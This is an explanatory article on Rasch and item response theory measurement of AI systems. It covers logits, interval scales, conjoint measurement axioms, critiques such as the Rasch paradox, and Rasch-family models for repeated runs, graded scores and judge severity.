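# Rasch measurement of AI systems: interval scales of capability and their standard errors

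## What is a Rasch scale, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A Rasch scale is a line on which test-takers and test questions both have a position. A test-taker's position is its ability, a question's position is its difficulty, and the difference between the two determines how likely the test-taker is to answer correctly. The scale is named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who published the model behind it in 1960 for school and intelligence tests. Researchers now apply the same model to AI systems, though they more often report a benchmark score, which is the percentage of tasks in a fixed collection that a system gets right. A benchmark score describes performance on that one collection, while a Rasch ability estimates something that should hold across collections. The estimate depends on assumptions that real data may not meet.

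### The response matrix and percent correct

A benchmark score and a Rasch ability estimate are both calculated from the same table, called a response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines it as having one row for each system under test, one column for each item (a question or task), and the outcome in each cell. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues on GitHub, has 134 rows and 500 columns. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. A SWE-bench row usually stands for a language model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools and handles errors, so the ability estimated from that row is that of the model and scaffold together.

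Averaging a row gives percent correct. This average depends on both the system and the items in the columns, and the two effects can't be separated from the average alone. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, has this problem. Its matrix of 72 systems by 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full, because older systems attempted earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones attempted all 1,055. Percentages for old and new systems are therefore based on different sets of problems. If the later problems are harder, percent correct understates the newer system's lead.

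Gains in a benchmark score are no easier to interpret than the score itself. Systems that go from 50% to 60% and from 88% to 98% both solve ten more items in every hundred, but the first cuts its failures by one fifth (from 50 to 40) and the second by five sixths (from 12 to 2). After 98%, even a far better successor can add at most two points. Similarly, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) point out in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* that items solved by every system or by none count towards accuracy but don't help tell systems apart.

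### Odds, logits and the Rasch equation

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 60% to odds of 1.5, 88% to odds of about 7.3, and 98% to odds of 49. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above, and it has no ceiling. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 logits, while going from 88% to 98% adds 1.90.

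The Rasch model sets the logit of success equal to ability minus difficulty. Writing θ for the system's ability and β for the item's difficulty, this gives

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

For a system at θ = 1 and an item at β = 0, the difference θ − β is 1, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. On an item at β = 1, the difference is zero and the probability is 50%. An item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of solving it.

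| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.09 | 95% |

The same ability can produce very different benchmark scores, depending on how difficult the items are. A system with ability θ = 1 would score about 88% on a benchmark whose items all had difficulty β = −1, and about 27% if they all had difficulty β = 2.

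Each step down the table multiplies the odds of success by 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, because the odds equal exp(θ − β) and adding 1 to θ multiplies them by exp(1). This holds for any value of β, so one extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item, easy or hard. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. One logit adds 23 percentage points to a 50% chance but only 7 points to an 88% chance.

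Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the general version. If two systems attempt the same item, the ratio of their odds of success is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the item's difficulty. Systems that took different tests can therefore be compared, provided that the difficulties of all the items are known on one scale and that the model fits the data. For the model to fit, a single ability must govern success on all the items, the log-odds of success must rise with ability at the same rate on every item, and the answers to different items must be independent given ability. Several questions about one reading passage can easily violate the last requirement.

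How much ability a ten-point gain represents also depends on the difficulty of the items. The figures of 0.41 and 1.90 logits assume that all the items on the test are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the items are at β = −4 and half at β = 4. A system at θ = 0 solves nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, and scores 50%. It must gain 2.6 logits to reach 60%, while going from 88% to 98% takes only 2.0. The gain from 50% to 60% is now the larger of the two in logits, which a reader could not tell from the percentages alone.

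When every system answers all the items on the same test, a Rasch analysis ranks the systems exactly as percent correct does, because under the Rasch model a system's total score contains all the information about its ability that is in its answers. The analysis changes the spacing between the systems, gives each position a standard error, and makes it possible to compare systems that took different sets of items.

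### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether the spacing means anything depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by the transformations one can apply to the numbers without losing what they represent.

An ordinal scale allows any transformation that preserves order. Mineral hardness, for example, is measured with numbers that only rank the minerals, so one could square them all without changing the ranking. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, allows only multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of another constant. Converting 10, 20 and 30 °C to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86 °F, and the two gaps are still equal. The ratios change, however, so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C in any sense that holds in both units. A ratio scale allows only multiplication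 by a positive constant, so "twice as much" remains true in any unit. Length and temperature measured from absolute zero are both ratio scales.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a numerical statement is meaningful when it stays true under every transformation that the scale allows. A leaderboard position is ordinal. Percent correct is a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, because 80 solved items are twice as many as 40, but as a measure of ability it supports only an ordering unless it is backed by a fitted statistical model. This affects the very common practice of averaging scores over several benchmarks. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he did not want to outlaw them, since they often lead to useful results.

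A Rasch scale is supposed to be an interval scale. The argument that it is one relies on the axioms of additive conjoint measurement, which are conditions on how the chances of success are ordered across pairings of systems and items. Even if it is an interval scale, its zero and unit are set by convention.

The zero of a Rasch scale is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − β unchanged, and so each predicted probability. Analysts therefore choose a zero, for example the average difficulty of the items. A system at θ = 2 is not "twice as able" as one at θ = 1, because with the zero one logit lower the same two systems would be at 3 and 2. The gap would still be one logit, and the stronger system would still have 2.72 times the weaker one's odds of success on any given item, since that ratio depends only on the gap.

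The unit is also a choice. It is the logit when the equation has no multiplier in front of θ − β. On the Elo scale, which began in chess and now also ranks chatbots, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. On the capability scale that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), 200 points correspond to a threefold change.

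### Item response theory and the two-parameter model

The Rasch model is the simplest member of item response theory, a family of statistical models that express the chance of a correct answer through the test-taker's ability and the characteristics of the item. The Rasch model gives each item one characteristic, its difficulty. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

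P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − β))).

Setting a = 1 for every item gives the Rasch model. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests.

Discrimination makes the model more flexible, but an extra unit of ability no longer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item. It multiplies them by 1.65 on an item with a = 0.5 and by 7.39 on an item with a = 2. Analysts therefore have to fix the unit in some other way, typically by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one.

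Which items a system solves also matters, since a success on a highly discriminating item counts for more. Lalor and colleagues found that high accuracy did not always mean a high ability score on the scale they built for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To build it, they collected answers from nearly 1,000 crowd workers on each of 180 sentence pairs and fitted models with varying discrimination and, for some items, a guessing floor. They then discarded pairs that fitted badly or barely discriminated.

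Specialists disagree about which model to prefer, partly because they disagree about what a model is for. In the Rasch tradition, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes it, the data must fit the model, and an item that does not fit is a defect in the test. Most users of item response theory instead choose the model that describes their data. They object that removing items to equalise discrimination discards information about which items separate strong systems from weak ones. But the logit has the same meaning on every item only if discrimination is equal, so the choice between the two models also determines the kind of scale that results.

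### A short history

Rasch trained as a mathematician and turned to psychological testing only in the mid-1950s. According to Andersen's obituary *Georg Rasch (1901-1980)*, he was then a consultant to the Danish social ministry, military psychologists and an educational research institute, and his task was to extract information about individuals from ability tests. In one of his first models, of children reading aloud, the expected number of misreadings was the product of one factor for the child and one for the text. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), he wrote the odds of a correct answer on an intelligence test as the product of the person's ability and the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns that product into the difference θ − β. He stressed that one could compare items without assuming anything about how ability is distributed among the people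 tested.

Item response theory later became standard in large-scale examinations, including the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. It reached machine learning in the 2010s. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) treated 128 trained classifiers as the test-takers and the individual examples in a dataset as the items. *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reported an increase in such work on language tasks. Recent studies use the Rasch model itself for different purposes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses the answers of many language models to grade the difficulty of training and test examples. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each system a separate ability in each language but holds a translated question at one difficulty, so that difficulty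 cancels when the languages are compared. Government bodies have also taken up related methods. CAISI has its capability scale, and a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), estimates item difficulties as part of a broader statistical treatment of benchmarks. Such work was still uncommon in 2025, when Perrier complained in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory and that its results are therefore largely incomparable.

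## Why would a Rasch scale have equal units?

Equal units are easy to justify for length because two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod anywhere along a ruler. Nobody can physically add the abilities of two test-takers in this way. *Fundamental Measurement*, a note on the history of the problem, quotes the physicist Norman Campbell, who held in 1920 that perfect measurement depends on a physical process of addition. According to Luce and Suppes (2002), in *Representational Measurement Theory*, some physicists and philosophers had concluded by the 1940s that psychologists could not measure anything soundly.

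In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way around this, called additive conjoint measurement. It applies where two factors jointly produce an outcome, and it derives equal units for both factors from the order of the outcomes alone. The standard treatment is the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. Stanford AIMS Lab applies it to AI tests, with the system and the item as the two factors and the probability of success as the outcome.

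### One factor as a ruler for the other

Suppose system A solves a hard item 30% of the time and an easy item 50% of the time. System B solves the hard item 50% of the time and the easy one 70% of the time, and system C solves the hard item 70% of the time. Switching from the hard item to the easy one raises A's success rate to B's rate on the hard item, and raises B's success rate to C's rate on the hard item. The difference in ability between A and B and the difference between B and C are therefore equal, because each matches the difference in difficulty between the two items.

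Luce and Suppes call a series of equally spaced objects like this one a "standard sequence". The centimetre marks on a ruler are another example. The argument depends only on which probabilities are equal, so squaring all of them would not affect it.

The result must not depend on which pair of items serves as the ruler. If a swap within a different pair matches the step from A to B, it must also match the step from B to C. Otherwise the two steps would be equal when measured with one pair and unequal when measured with the other. The axioms of conjoint measurement rule out this inconsistency.

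### The cancellation axioms

The argument starts with an order on all pairings of a system with an item, where (a, x) ≽ (b, y) means that system a is at least as likely to solve item x as system b is to solve item y. The order must cover every two pairings and be transitive, so that if (a, x) ≽ (b, y) and (b, y) ≽ (c, z), then (a, x) ≽ (c, z).

Single cancellation requires the systems to have the same order of ability on every item, and the items to have the same order of difficulty for every system. Otherwise, we can't call one system stronger than another without naming an item. The axiom fails if one system beats another on mathematics but loses to it on coding.

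Double cancellation concerns the spacing. For any three systems a, b, c and any three items x, y, z:

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

The reason for this rule becomes clear if one assumes that an additive scale exists. Let f be the contribution of the system and g the contribution of the item (its easiness), so that a higher sum means a better chance of success. The two conditions then become

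f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

Adding the two inequalities puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion of the rule. Any data that come from an additive scale must therefore satisfy the rule.

The following probabilities of success do not:

| | Item x | Item y | Item z |
|---|---|---|---|
| System a | .20 | .40 | .50 |
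| System b | .35 | .60 | .80 |
| System c | .55 | .75 | .90 |

The systems rank c, b, a on every item, and every system finds z easiest and x hardest. Single cancellation therefore holds, and a leaderboard built on these items would look consistent. System a's .40 on item y is at least b's .35 on item x, so moving from x to y is worth at least as much as moving from a to b. System b's .80 on z is at least c's .75 on y, so moving from y to z is worth at least as much as moving from b to c. Together, these imply that moving from x to z is worth at least as much as moving from a to c, so a should do at least as well on z as c does on x, but a scores .50 and c scores .55.

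No choice of numbers for the systems and items can fix this. Converting the probabilities to logits, logarithms or any other scale doesn't help either, because every rescaling that preserves order leaves .50 below .55. The three systems can therefore be ranked on these items, but they can't be placed on an additive scale.

A table can also satisfy single and double cancellation without having an additive representation. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) points to a published example. To be additive, larger tables must satisfy further conditions of the same kind, which involve longer chains of comparisons.

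### The representation theorem

Two more conditions ensure there are enough systems and items to construct the scale. Restricted solvability means that if a target probability lies between a system's chances of success on two items, there is an item on which the system has exactly that chance. Likewise, if the target lies between two systems' chances on the same item, there is a system with exactly that chance on it. The Archimedean condition means that no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps will exceed any gap.

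If the order satisfies the cancellation axioms and these two conditions, the representation theorem guarantees that there are numbers f for the systems and g for the items such that

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

A uniqueness clause permits replacing f and g only by αf + k and αg + m, where α is any positive number and k and m are any constants. Each factor's zero can be chosen separately, but α is the same for both. Systems and items therefore lie on interval scales with a common unit, and one unit of extra ability exactly offsets one unit of extra difficulty.

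Real benchmarks have finitely many items, so solvability is an idealisation, and without it the spacing is less definite than in the theorem. If a's chance on item z were .58 instead of .50, the table above would have an additive scale. Abilities of 0, 2 and 3 with easiness values of 0, 2.5 and 4 would put all nine cells in the right order. With the same easiness values, so would abilities of 0, 2 and 2.6, or 0, 2 and 3.4. In every solution the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c, but the second gap could be 30% or 70% of the first.

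*Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* addresses the separate mathematical problem of uniqueness on finite sets. Adding systems and items generally narrows the range of solutions. A Rasch analysis of the same nine cells would still give a single number for each gap, but any precision beyond what the order of the cells provides comes from the curve that the Rasch model assumes.

### Where the Rasch model fits in

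The Rasch model has the additive form, with ability θ as the system's contribution and −β, the negative of difficulty, as the item's. More generally, any model of the form

P(success) = Φ(θ − β)

has it, where Φ is a link function, an increasing curve that turns the difference into a probability. Since Φ is increasing, the pairings have the same order by probability as by θ − β, and the cancellation axioms hold automatically. The logistic curve gives the Rasch model. The cumulative normal curve gives the probit model, which is just as additive.

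Conjoint measurement theory does not specify the curve, as Perline and colleagues note, but it does limit the choice. If solvability holds, two curves can make the same set of probabilities additive only if one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, because the uniqueness clause requires their scales to differ only in zero and unit. The logistic and normal curves are not related in this way, so exact probabilities could distinguish them. Ordinary test data rarely will, because the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point once their units are matched.

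Two statistical properties single out the logistic curve. One has the name "specific objectivity", which Rasch gave to comparisons of test-takers that do not depend on the items used, and comparisons of items that do not depend on the test-takers. For two systems, it follows from the ratio of their odds on the same item, in which β cancels:

exp(θ₁ − β) / exp(θ₂ − β) = exp(θ₁ − θ₂).

Exchanging the roles, the odds of one system on two items have the ratio exp(β₂ − β₁), whatever the system's ability.

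Under any additive model, the gap θ₁ − θ₂ is the same for all items. The logistic curve also lets us estimate the gap by counting the items that exactly one of the two systems solves. On every item, the probability that system 1 succeeds and system 2 fails, divided by the probability of the reverse, is again the ratio of their odds, exp(θ₁ − θ₂). If there are 100 items that only one system solves, and system 1 solves 73 of them, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or about one logit, and we can calculate it without knowing how hard any of the items was.

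### Why the total score requires the logistic curve

The other property is sufficiency. A total score is sufficient for ability if, once it is known, knowing which items the system solved adds no information about its ability. If answers are independent given ability, the Rasch model is the only additive model with this property, and two items are enough to show this.

Take a system that solved exactly one of them. The probability that it solved only item 1, divided by the probability that it solved only item 2, equals its odds on item 1 divided by its odds on item 2. If the total score is sufficient, this ratio cannot depend on θ; otherwise, knowing which item the system solved would say something about its ability. Writing L(z) for the logit of Φ(z), the difference

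L(θ − β₁) − L(θ − β₂)

must therefore stay constant as θ changes. Since this has to hold for items any distance apart, L must rise by the same amount over any two intervals of equal length. An increasing function that does so is a straight line. The logit of success is then c(θ − β) for some positive constant c, because difficulty is the point at which the logit is zero, and choosing the unit so that c = 1 gives the Rasch equation. Stanford AIMS Lab proves the result for any number of items, and also the converse, that the total score is always sufficient under the Rasch model.

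If two items have difficulties β = 0 and β = 2, a system that solves exactly one of them is exp(2), or 7.39, times as likely to solve the easier one as the harder one. The probability that it solves the easier one is therefore 88%, whether the system is strong or weak.

Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that anyone who reports average accuracy as a full summary of a system's ability is assuming that the total score is sufficient, and should check whether the Rasch model fits. This assumption often goes unstated because accuracy is so easy to calculate that it seems to need no model.

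### What unequal discrimination does to the unit

In the two-parameter model, the gap between two systems on item j, measured in log-odds, is aⱼ(θ₁ − θ₂), where aⱼ is the item's discrimination. Take two items that both have difficulty β = 0, one with a = 0.5 and the other with a = 2:

| | Chance on the item with a = 0.5 | Chance on the item with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System at θ = −1 | 38% | 12% |
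| System at θ = 1 | 62% | 88% |

The two systems are one logit apart on the flatter item and four logits apart on the steeper one, and nothing in the data determines which item should set the unit. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that if analysts fix the unit by convention, θ is an interval scale only by stipulation.

The two systems still rank in the same order on both items, but the order of the items now depends on the system. The steeper item is the harder of the two for the weak system and the easier for the strong one. This violates the half of single cancellation that concerns items, so no additive scale can reproduce the four percentages.

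The total score also stops being a sufficient statistic for ability. If the system at θ = 1 solves exactly one of these two items, it solves the steeper one 82% of the time, compared with 18% for the system at θ = −1. Which item a system solved is now evidence about its ability, so the two-parameter model weights each success by the item's discrimination.

### Does a good fit establish equal units?

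If the Rasch model is true, the cancellation axioms hold. It is much more controversial whether one can infer from a good statistical fit that ability itself has equal units.

Perline and colleagues presented the Rasch model as a practical form of conjoint measurement. The axioms of conjoint measurement are deterministic, so a single contrary comparison refutes them, and any real set of answers contains some chance results. The Rasch model allows for chance and comes with ordinary statistical tests. To show the connection, they analysed two sets of human data. The first covered 490 released convicts and recorded nine facts about each, such as employment and drug history, that the US Board of Parole used to predict success on parole. The second contained the intelligence test results of 1,094 Danish recruits, which Rasch had analysed earlier. They compared Rasch estimates with the results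 of a program that searches for the increasing transformation that brings the data closest to additivity. The ability estimates from the two methods correlated at .997 for the parole data and .990 for the recruits.

The agreement is impressive, but it does not show that the data were additive. Double cancellation failed in 24% of the strictly testable 3×3 sub-tables in the parole data and in 11% of those in the recruits' data. An earlier study of loudness, which Perline and colleagues used as a baseline, found failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Even the recruits' data, which Rasch considered a satisfactory fit, violated the axiom at least four times as often as the loudness judgments did. The parole data passed the overall test of Rasch fit, but in a more specific test the difficulty of six of the nine items shifted with ability.

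Perline and colleagues also checked whether persons and items share a common unit. If so, the same multiplier should convert both sets of Rasch estimates to the other program's scale. The multipliers were .93 and .92 for the recruits, and .86 and .72 for the parole data. The recruit data, which fit better, came much closer to having a common unit.

Tests of this kind involve some circularity. Nobody can put the same question to a person many times and get independent answers, so the probabilities in the table cannot be observed for any individual. Perline and colleagues estimated them by grouping people with the same total score, and they acknowledged that only the Rasch model justifies this grouping. By contrast, one can run an AI system on the same item repeatedly and estimate each probability directly.

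The psychologist Joel Michell has persistently criticised researchers for inferring equal units from a good fit to the Rasch model. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, he demands that they show an attribute is quantitative before claiming to measure it. In 2002 he concluded that no area of traditional psychometrics had evidence of this. In a passage that Ward quotes, he complained that textbooks explain misfit by several dimensions, unequal discrimination or dependent answers, but never mention the possibility that the attribute is not quantitative.

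Andrew Kyngdon made a related objection in 2008. Conjoint measurement derives numbers from an observable order among things. The Rasch model maps probabilities, which are already numbers, to other numbers, so in Kyngdon's view it has no empirical objects or events at its base. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) applies the same criticism to Gerhard Fischer's well-known proof that Rasch parameters are unique up to a change of zero and unit. The proof does not establish that the abilities behind those parameters have equal steps.

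*Measurement and Mind* gives a medical example from the measurement theorist Johann Pfanzagl. A blood test reports the height of sediment in a tube in millimetres, and the height rises with the severity of disease. Millimetres are equal units of height, but a drug that lowers the sediment from 75 to 60 mm is not necessarily more effective than one that lowers it from 65 to 55 mm. In the same way, equal steps in log-odds could be unequal steps in whatever produces the successes. This affects claims about an underlying ability separate from the odds of solving items, but not claims about the odds themselves.

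The Rasch model can also fit data well when no ability is being measured. *Measurement and Mind* cites a 1978 demonstration that the model fits simulated coin tosses very well. Coin tosses do satisfy the model, with all abilities equal and all difficulties equal, so fit alone cannot show that a test measures anything. A more direct challenge comes from Kyngdon's 2011 study, which tested the conjoint axioms on reading-test data that fitted the Rasch model and found support for the cancellation axioms only under specific conditions.

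### The Rasch paradox

Michell's best-known argument is the Rasch paradox. Suppose the uncertainty in the answers is measurement error and all of it could be removed. A test-taker would then solve every item below its ability and fail every item above it. This pattern is called a Guttman scale, and it contains only an order. Two systems that fall between the same two neighbouring items would have identical results, and nobody could tell whether a gap that spans one item is large or small. Removing all error would therefore turn an interval scale into an ordinal one, whereas in other sciences removing error improves a measurement.

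If all the item curves have the same slope c, the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−c(θ − β))). The less random the answers are, the larger c is. For any finite c, the spacing can be recovered from the probabilities. As c grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and in the limit the spacing can no longer be recovered from them. The equal units of a Rasch scale therefore depend on the randomness in the answers.

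In *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, the psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh (2004) rejected the broader charge that their field avoids testing its assumptions. They argued that item response models use probabilities because researchers need them to deal with measurement error. Michell (2004) answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that nothing in their reply refuted his thesis. A decade later, in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) was still defending the paradox, this time against Klaas Sijtsma and Stephen Humphry.

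The paradox is much weaker if the probability of success is itself what we want to measure, rather than a distorted view of a fixed ability to solve or not solve an item. A biased coin has a definite chance of landing heads, and removing the randomness would eliminate that chance rather than reveal it more precisely. An AI system that samples its answers at random likewise has a definite chance of solving each item. If the system instead always gives the same answer to an item, its success rate over repeated runs is 0 or 1, and the probability in the Rasch equation has to describe something else, such as the share of items of a given difficulty that the system solves. Anyone who reports a scale based on such a share should specify which items it refers to.

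Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, took a middle position in reply to Kyngdon. They agreed that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, but said that it could. They thought the answer depends on what one accepts as an empirical relational system, meaning the observable objects and relations that the numbers stand for, and they considered this an unsettled philosophical question. If probabilities of success count as observable, the axioms describe the order among them. It is easier to accept that these probabilities are observable for a system that can be run a thousand times than for a person who answers once. The objection about measurement error then becomes a practical matter of how many times one can run the system.

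Rasch was more cautious than many of his followers. *Measurement and Mind* quotes a 1961 passage in which he warned that replacing observations with quantitative parameters does not by itself give an interval scale, or even an appropriate order.

### Should the data fit the model, or the model the data?

Rasch practitioners use the argument about units to justify removing an item with unusually high or low discrimination, because the item measures in a different unit from the rest. Those who would rather keep the item and estimate its discrimination can reasonably reply that a scale that fits its data is good enough for ranking systems or selecting items.

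The statistician Harvey Goldstein also objected to the insistence on a single dimension. *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* contains his criticism and replies from John Michael Linacre and Fisher. Linacre answers that anyone who speaks of "more" or "less" of something already treats it as one dimension. People do talk this way, but that doesn't show that a particular set of items has only one dimension.

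AI benchmarks offer some evidence that misfitting items deserve suspicion. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Sang Truong and colleagues (2025), who searched nine benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, for items that correlate negatively or only weakly with the others. Human experts found up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark to be invalid. The defects included wrong answer keys and graders that did not accept "$7.00" as equal to "7". These results support inspecting such items, but they do not favour the Rasch model over the two-parameter model. Both models predict positive correlations, because under both, success on every item becomes more likely with ability. An item with a wrong answer key is therefore a problem for both models, but a sound item with a steep curve fails to fit only the Rasch model.

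The Rasch model can fit badly because the items have different discriminations or because they share a curve that is not logistic. In the second case the scale still has equal units, and only the sufficiency of the total score is lost. In 1999 the psychometrician Hartmann Scheiblechner proposed a model that separates the two possibilities. It keeps the difference θ − β but estimates the shape of the curve from the data, requiring only that the curve never fall. *Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, places this model between a purely ordinal one and the Rasch model. If Scheiblechner's model fits well, the failure of the logistic curve is not in itself a reason to remove items.

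Stanford AIMS Lab warns that deleting enough items can almost always produce an additive set, even from random noise. Deletion is easier to defend if the analyst sets the rule in advance and then checks the remaining items on new results. Deleting items also changes what the scale measures. If coding items fit badly next to mathematics items, dropping them may leave an excellent scale of mathematical ability, but the analyst can no longer present it as a scale of general capability. Additivity also does not show which attribute the scale measures. If systems were trained on a coding benchmark, their results could satisfy every axiom and form a perfectly additive scale of memorisation.

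## Which Rasch-family model suits which kind of AI test?

The Rasch equation applies to a single attempt at a task, scored as success or failure. Many AI tests produce other data, such as several runs of the same task, marks from 1 to 5, or votes for the better of two answers. The Rasch family has a model for each of these. All the models set a logit equal to a sum of terms, but they differ in which outcomes the logit compares and which terms they add.

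| Data | Model | Outcomes compared | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of successes in n runs | Binomial Rasch | Success or failure in one run | θ − β |
| Graded scores with the same steps on every item | Rating scale | Score k or score k − 1 | θ − β − τₖ |
| Graded scores with different steps on each item | Partial credit | Score k or score k − 1 | θ − βₖ |
| Graded scores from several judges | Many-facet | Score k or score k − 1 | θ − β − α − τₖ |
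| Head-to-head votes | Bradley–Terry | Win or loss | θ₁ − θ₂ |

τₖ is the location of the step to score k, βₖ is the difficulty of that step on one particular item, and α is the severity of the judge. No term has a multiplier, so one extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.72 in every row.

### Repeated pass/fail runs

An AI system can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so evaluators often run it several times. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with the Rasch probability p, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

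P(k successes in n runs) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The logit of p is still θ − β.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. In their main analysis, they used a simpler rule that counts a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeed. The two approaches gave similar results in predicting success on new tasks.

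The choice matters more for measuring the distance between systems. Suppose each task is run five times. A system one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds in 73% of single runs but has an 88% chance of succeeding in most of the five, which is a logit of 1.95. A system two logits above succeeds in 88% of single runs and has a 98.6% chance of succeeding in most of the five, which is a logit of 4.25. The majority rule therefore stretches the scale, and stretches large gaps more than small ones.

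The binomial model can be wrong when a system has a persistent blind spot on a task that its ability suggests it should solve half the time. Five independent runs, each with a 50% chance of success, all end the same way only about 6% of the time. If tasks of medium difficulty usually give five successes or five failures, the model's probability is wrong for those runs.

### Graded scores and thresholds

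The psychometrician David Andrich published the rating scale model in 1978. It compares each score with the one just below it:

ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − β − τₖ.

The value τₖ is called a threshold. When θ − β equals τₖ, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely. For an item of difficulty β = 0 with scores from 0 to 3 and thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, the model gives these probabilities:

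| Ability | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.40 |

The first extra logit of ability adds 0.48 to the mean score and the second adds 0.42. Equal gains in mean score, like equal gains in percentage, therefore don't represent equal gains in ability.

The rating scale model suits tests where every item uses the same categories, such as "poor" to "excellent". Geoff Masters's partial credit model, from 1982, gives each item its own steps. It would suit coding tasks that earn one point if the program runs, two if it passes the visible tests and three if it also passes the hidden ones. The step from two points to three might be trivial on one task and very hard on another.

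Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. If the threshold for score 2 lies below the threshold for score 1, 1 is not the most likely score at any ability. Andrich regards this as evidence that the categories do not represent increasing amounts of the attribute. Analysts often respond by merging neighbouring categories.

Some models with thresholds, such as the graded response model, are outside the Rasch family. The graded response model describes the chance of scoring at least k and gives each item its own discrimination. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi et al., 2026) applies it to a language model acting as judge, treating versions of the judge's prompt as items, including one with typing errors and one with a paraphrase. Letting discrimination vary shows which versions separate good answers from bad ones most sharply, but the scale's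 unit then becomes a convention, as in the two-parameter model.

### Scores from judges

When people or language models mark the answers, the score also depends on who did the marking. The many-facet model, which Linacre published in 1989, adds a severity term for each judge:

ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − β − α − τₖ.

In the many-facet Rasch model, a "facet" is anything that contributes a term to the sum, such as the system, the item or the judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this model for leaderboards based on direct scoring, because otherwise a system with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge. More data would not fix this if the same judges kept scoring the same systems.

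Suppose a lenient judge with α = −1 and a severe judge with α = 1 both mark an answer of quality θ = 1, using the item from the table above. For the lenient judge, the sum θ − β − α is 2, so the average mark is 2.40. For the severe judge it is 0, and the average mark is 1.50. A weaker answer, of quality θ = 0.5, would get these marks:

| | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark for the better answer | 2.40 | 1.50 |
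| Average mark for the weaker answer | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| Better answer's location before correction | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Better answer's location after correction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weaker answer's location before correction | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Weaker answer's location after correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

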